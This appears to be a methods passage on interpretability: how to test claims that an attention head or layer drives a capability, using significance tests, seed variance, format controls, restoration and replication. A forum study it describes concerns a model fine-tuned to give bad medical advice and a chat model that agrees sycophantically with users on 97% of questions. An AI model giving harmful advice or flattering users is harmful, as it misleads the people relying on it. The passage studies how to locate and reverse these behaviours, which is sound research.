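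Some localisation claims about attention heads have held up well. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so after "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs" it raises the probability of "Dursley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, reported that these heads appeared during a short stage of training in which the models' use of earlier text suddenly improved. Changing the design of small models so that induction heads could form sooner made the improvement come sooner too, and disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. The evidence for larger models was mainly correlational.

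*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a few examples illustrate. Learning a task from examples in the prompt depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these had been induction heads earlier in training. The copying behaviour of induction heads is still well established, but it explains less of a large model's ability to learn from examples than researchers once thought.

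Retrieval heads are a second case. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy a requested fact from a long text into the answer. They found such heads in every model family they examined, but fewer than 5% of heads did this consistently. Disabling these heads made models miss the fact or invent one, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did little harm. The claim is based on this comparison, as well as on what the heads attend to and what the model copies. It covers a group of heads and one simple operation, copying from the text, not a whole capability such as reading comprehension.

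## Checks before claiming that a component matters

A sweep usually turns up a few components that seem to matter. It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to test, to avoid wasting much work on a false lead.

This section uses one invented example to illustrate the checks. An experimenter sweeps a 32-layer model, using 300 questions per test. Noise in the attention block of layer 12 lowers accuracy on written arithmetic from 80% to 44%, but lowers accuracy on four-option trivia only from 80% to 74%. The experimenter wants to claim that this block does arithmetic.

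### Luck

The model has 64 attention and MLP blocks, so testing each on 10 tasks makes 640 comparisons. If no block mattered for any task, about 32 comparisons would still have a p-value below 0.05. With 300 questions and 70% accuracy, a score has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the errors were independent, the largest drop among the 64 blocks would be about six points on a given task, and the largest among all 640 results would be about eight.

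Comparing the intact and damaged models question by question is a more sensitive test than comparing their accuracy percentages. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact one-sided McNemar test for compressed models, and it suits a sweep equally well. The test uses only the questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. If the damage made no difference on average, each of these answers would be as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

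Suppose noise turns 18 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, a net loss of 4.7 points on 300 questions. The McNemar test treats each changed answer as a coin toss, and the chance of 18 or more heads in 22 tosses is 0.002. An experimenter who instead compared the two accuracies using their separate standard errors would get a p-value of about 0.11 and might dismiss the loss. If 60 answers had become wrong and 46 right, the net loss would be the same, but the McNemar p-value would be about 0.10.

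This test shows only that one noised copy of the model is worse than the original. Another random draw at the same dose may do much less harm. If scores from different seeds typically differ by 12 points, as they did in Wang and Bagci's experiments, and the differences are roughly normal, single-seed scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The standard error is then 5.5 points for the average of five seeds and 2.7 for the average of 20. Asking more questions doesn't reduce these errors. Scores may vary less with mild noise in a single block than with the whole-model damage in those experiments, but the experimenter has to measure this.

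A simple way to account for variation between seeds is to calculate the drop for each seed and run a sign-flip test, as Roll and colleagues did for their matched lesions. The test measures how often randomly reversing the signs of the drops gives an average at least as large as the real one. With five seeds, there are 32 combinations of signs, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/32, or about 0.03. The simplest correction for 640 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by 640 and so requires a p-value below 0.00008, which takes at least 14 seeds per comparison.

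It takes less compute to use the sweep as a screen and retest only the best candidates with new seeds and new questions. With five candidates, the significance threshold is 0.05/5, or 0.01, which a test with seven seeds can reach. The new questions should not be reworded versions of the old ones.

A retest also corrects the size of the effect, because a component with the largest measured drop has usually had bad luck as well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a similar problem, in which a program tries several changes and keeps the one that scores best. On average, the score of the winner overstates its true effect by

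(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate. For 64 components, κ is about 2.35. If the measured drops have a standard deviation of four points and half their variance is real, the largest drop overstates the damage by 0.5 × 4 × 2.35, or 4.7 points. The calculation assumes normal distributions, so it doesn't suit a sweep in which adding noise to either of two blocks destroys performance and adding it to any of the other 62 has no effect.

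Selection can matter a great deal when random noise improves a model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) created up to 5,000 copies of a model, added small Gaussian noise to all the weights of each copy, and selected the copies that scored best on a task. They found many copies that beat the original on one task but did worse on others, and concluded that large pretrained models have many task specialists close to them in weight space.

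Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, ran the search on OLMo 3 7B with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The best copy beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck alone could produce the 11-point gain. At 67% accuracy, 200 questions give a standard error of 3.3 points, so the best of several thousand copies with the same true accuracy as the original would gain 11 or 12 points if the errors were independent. On new questions, copies from the top 50 averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4%, and the original scored 67.7%.

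Luck may also account for some of the apparent specialisation. Gan and Isola rank the copies on each task and subtract the average correlation between the rankings from 1. A result near 1 means that copies good at one task do no better than average on the others, but rankings made up entirely of sampling error would produce the same result. Retesting the apparent specialists on new questions would distinguish specialisation from luck. Some improvements do seem real. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) scored sets of 20 noised copies again, and an average of a fifth counted as experts on GSM8K across 18 models.

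The gains from adding noise depended little on where it was added. When Dufour and colleagues selected the best 50 noised copies and let them vote on each answer, accuracy on Countdown rose from 66.6% to 90.8%. When they added noise to only one component of the first layer, such as its key matrix, the same procedure gave at least 85% of that gain, whichever component they chose. Someone who had tried only the key matrix might have concluded that it was limiting the model's skill at Countdown.

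In the invented example, chance could explain the six-point drop in trivia but not the 36-point drop in arithmetic. Suppose the experimenter repeats both tests with ten new seeds and new questions. The averages stay the same, and the noise lowers the arithmetic score by at least 20 points with every seed. If the arithmetic drop had vanished, the experimenter would have had to abandon the claim that the component matters for arithmetic.

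### Format and guessing

The two tests differ in format, so the experimenter corrects for guessing and asks both kinds of question both ways.

| Test | Intact, % correct | With noise, % correct | Loss after correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, written | 80 | 44 | 45% |
| Trivia, written | 70 | 41 | 41% |
| Arithmetic, four options | 90 | 80 | 15% |
| Trivia, four options | 80 | 74 | 11% |

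The original comparison was between losses of 45% and 11%. In either format, the two subjects differ by only four points, which is within the sampling error for 300 questions. The results therefore no longer support the claim that the block does arithmetic.

The large drop in the written answers still needs explaining. Writing an answer is usually more fragile than choosing one, but only by a factor of about 1.5 in Wang and Bagci's experiments. The model keeps 0.846 of its corrected score on four-option arithmetic, so with a factor of 1.5 it should keep 0.846^1.5, or 0.78, when it writes the answers. That would be an accuracy of 62%, well above the measured 44%.

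The next step is to read the failed outputs. Suppose that 24 of the 36 lost points come from answers that give the right sum and then add a second, unrequested sum. If only the content is scored, arithmetic accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, a relative loss of 15%, the same as in the four-option test. The noise seems to have damaged the model's ability to stop after the answer more than its ability to add. A report should give the strict score, the content score and the share of answers in the wrong form so that readers can check this.

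A change in answer format can also raise the score. Gan and Isola examined how their 50 best copies of Qwen2.5 3B answered 1,319 GSM8K questions. On 12.3% of the questions, the copies' vote corrected a wrong answer by the original model. On another 19.0%, the original model's number was already right, but the marking program rejected the form in which it was written.

The experimenter now has a narrower claim to test, that noise in layer 12's attention block makes the model break the required form.

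### Dose and difficulty

The experimenter next adds noise to every attention block at several doses and plots the written arithmetic score against the four-option score. If the points for layer 12 lie on the same curve as those for the other blocks, the noise there may just have been stronger, and the result doesn't support the claim. In the example, the layer 12 points lie well below that curve. At the dose in the table, the measured score of 44% is 18 points below the predicted 62%, and the average of ten seeds has a standard error of about four points. The 62% prediction comes from damage to whole models, so the curves for the other blocks are the better comparison.

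If four-option arithmetic had lost clearly more than four-option trivia, the experimenter would also have to match the questions on margin. The experimenter would measure the answer margin of every question in the intact model, pair each arithmetic question with a trivia question of nearly equal margin, and drop questions without a match. If the paired arithmetic and trivia questions then lose equally, difficulty explains the gap. The experimenter should form the pairs before looking at the damaged model's scores. Matching works best with listed options, where margins are more predictive.

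For the claim about form, the relevant margin is the difference in score between stopping and writing another token. If stopping scores only slightly higher in the intact model, almost any noise will make the model keep writing. A small margin could explain why form breaks easily in general, but not why it breaks more often with noise in layer 12, because the intact model's margin is the same whichever block the experimenter damages.

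### Matched controls

The most direct control is to add equally damaging noise to each of the other 31 attention blocks, using the dose that lowers four-option trivia to 74%. Suppose written arithmetic then scores between 58% and 66%, compared with 44% when the noise is in layer 12. That layer 12 scores lowest is weak evidence, because some block has to be lowest and the experimenter picked layer 12 for its low score. The 14-point gap between layer 12 and the next-lowest block, measured with new seeds and questions, is better evidence.

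The experimenter should then replace the block's output with its average over ordinary text. If the model again stops after its answer, the noisy update caused the failure to stop, and nothing suggests that the model depends on what the block supplied. If written arithmetic still falls to 52%, again mostly because of answers in the wrong form, the model seems to depend on something in the block's output that varies between inputs.

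Dufour and colleagues' work suggests a control that leaves the weights unchanged and gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed random bonus or penalty. In their experiments, this improved reasoning scores about as much as noise in all the weights did. They argue that small weight noise, wherever it enters, acts mainly by shifting the model's final scores for the tokens. At the noise level they used, a linear approximation of that shift reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's top choice of token. At six times that level, it reproduced only 25.3%. If random bonuses and penalties break as many answers as noise in layer 12 does, for the same drop in trivia performance, the failure doesn't need an explanation specific to that layer.

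Another control is to run the whole procedure on a network with random, untrained weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several common interpretability methods give plausible explanations of such networks. The paper is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions.

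To estimate how many dissociations a search finds by chance, the experimenter can split the arithmetic questions at random into two halves, treat them as two tasks, and search for components that affect one and spare the other. Any dissociations found this way are false. If the experimenter finds six of them, and eight when comparing the real tasks, most of the eight are probably false too. Sweeping an untrained network instead would be uninformative, because its scores are at chance before any noise is added.

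### Groups and restoration

The next check is for backup components. Suppose adding noise to the attention block in either layer 10 or layer 14 has little effect, but adding it to both while leaving layer 12 intact breaks as many answers as adding it to layer 12's block alone. The model then relies on several blocks to keep its answers in the right form, and the claim that layer 12 alone does this is false.

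In a restoration test, the experimenter adds noise to all 32 attention blocks, then restores the original weights of one block at a time. If written arithmetic rises from 20% to 26% when layer 12's block is restored, and to 27% when layer 13's is, then restoring layer 12's block isn't enough to bring the right form back, and restoring layer 13's helps slightly more.

An exploratory study posted on a forum screened many components individually, then tested a group of them together. It divided a version of Qwen2.5 7B that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks). It looked for units that would make the advice safe again if their values were copied from the original model while the retrained one was answering.

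The search began with the 200 units whose weights the extra training had changed most. Each unit was copied in separately to measure its effect on the model's preference for safe answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Units that clearly helped were then tested on unrelated science questions. They were added to a set one at a time, and each was kept only if the set improved and the science score held up. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

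A language model graded written answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version of the model had produced each one. It rated 30 answers safe for the original model, 3 for the retrained model, and 27 for the retrained model with the 17 heads copied in. Together, the 17 heads are therefore enough to restore most of the safe behaviour in this test.

The study doesn't show that the bad advice is located in those heads. The first filter removed 808 units without testing them, and the author later found that the size of a unit's weight change had almost no relation to its effect on behaviour (rank correlation −0.17), so some of the discarded units may have worked just as well. Copying the heads raised the margin by 8.0 on the medical questions and by 4.3 on the science questions, so the effect wasn't confined to medicine. Copying 17 random units raised the margins by 1.5 and 0.2.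 The author also notes that the study didn't test whether copying the retrained model's heads into the original turns its advice bad.

A second search in the same study is closer to a component sweep, because the author zeroed units in an ordinary chat model. The search targeted sycophancy, and the model initially agreed with the user on 97% of two-choice questions. Zeroing a single head or MLP slice in the layers that had looked most important changed this rate by at most three points. Zeroing a group of 12 units lowered it to 78%, while two other personality traits and the science score changed by no more than three points. Someone who tested only single units would probably have concluded that none of them mattered.

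The same search shows why one control task is not enough. The three units with the strongest effects were heads in the first layer, and all three passed the science check. But adding noise to them also lowered the score for agreeableness, another of the traits, from 99% to between 51% and 82%. These figures are rough because the study used one seed and about 150 questions per score.

The number of units in a group can also affect the result. Wang and colleagues repeated their selection with the top 0.5% to 10% of units, and settled on 2% after finding that the pattern across grammar tasks stayed similar.

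### Other wordings and other models

A component may matter for one prompt but not for the task in general. Models can use partly different attention heads for the same task depending on whether the prompt describes the task or shows worked examples. The experimenter in the example should therefore ask for the sums in several ways, such as after a few solved problems, inside a story, or with the answer in words. If noise in layer 12 breaks the form with only one of these prompts, the claim should cover only that prompt.

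Counting the prompt wordings that show an effect is more informative than reporting only the average. In Roll and colleagues' study, the difference between attention and MLP lesions had the same direction as the overall average for 18 of 20 prompts, but for only 77 of 97 model-prompt combinations. These counts show that the effect is common but has many exceptions.

Before repeating the sweep on a second model, the experimenter has to decide what would count as the same result, since layer 12 in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. They might predict that noise in some attention block between 30% and 50% of the way up will break the form of written answers without lowering scores on four-option questions. Two versions of one model are a weak test because they share most of their training and would be expected to give similar results. Roll and colleagues found an average correlation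 of 0.857 between the symptom profiles of base and instruction-tuned versions.

The forum study repeated the medical search on Llama 3.1 8B and at first found only five units, which had little effect. After the study tried 13 settings for the science check and loosened it, the search found 14 units, which raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama. This supports the general claim that a small group of units can restore safe answers, but it doesn't show whether the 17 heads in Qwen are special. Trying 13 settings also brings back the problem of picking the best of many draws, so the chosen setting needs a test on a third model.

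A result that doesn't recur in a second model may still be true of the first, so the claim should name the first model.

### How strongly to word the claim

Each wording in the table needs the evidence beside it and the evidence in the rows above.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This score fell when we added noise to this component." | Both scores, the dose, and the number of components and tasks tested |
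| "Noise in this component lowers this score." | A similar drop with new seeds and new questions, after correction for the number of tests |
| "Noise in this component impairs this capability." | A loss in more than one answer format, corrected for chance, that remains under content scoring |
| "It impairs this capability more than that one." | A gap that persists across doses and between questions matched on margin |
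| "This capability depends on this component." | A larger loss than from equally damaging noise elsewhere, and a loss when an average output replaces the component's own |
| "No other component can take its place." | Tests of pairs and groups, and restoration of single components in a damaged model |
| "This component carries out the capability." | The same result across wordings, little effect on a wide range of other tasks, and an account of what the component computes that correctly predicts its output on new inputs |

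The experimenter in the example wanted to use the wording in the last row for arithmetic, but the evidence for arithmetic only supports the wording in the third row. The evidence for keeping answers in the required form supports the fifth row, in one model. The last row requires an account of what the component computes, which a sweep can't provide. For that, researchers have to study what the component reads and writes, as they did for the heads that copy facts from a long text.
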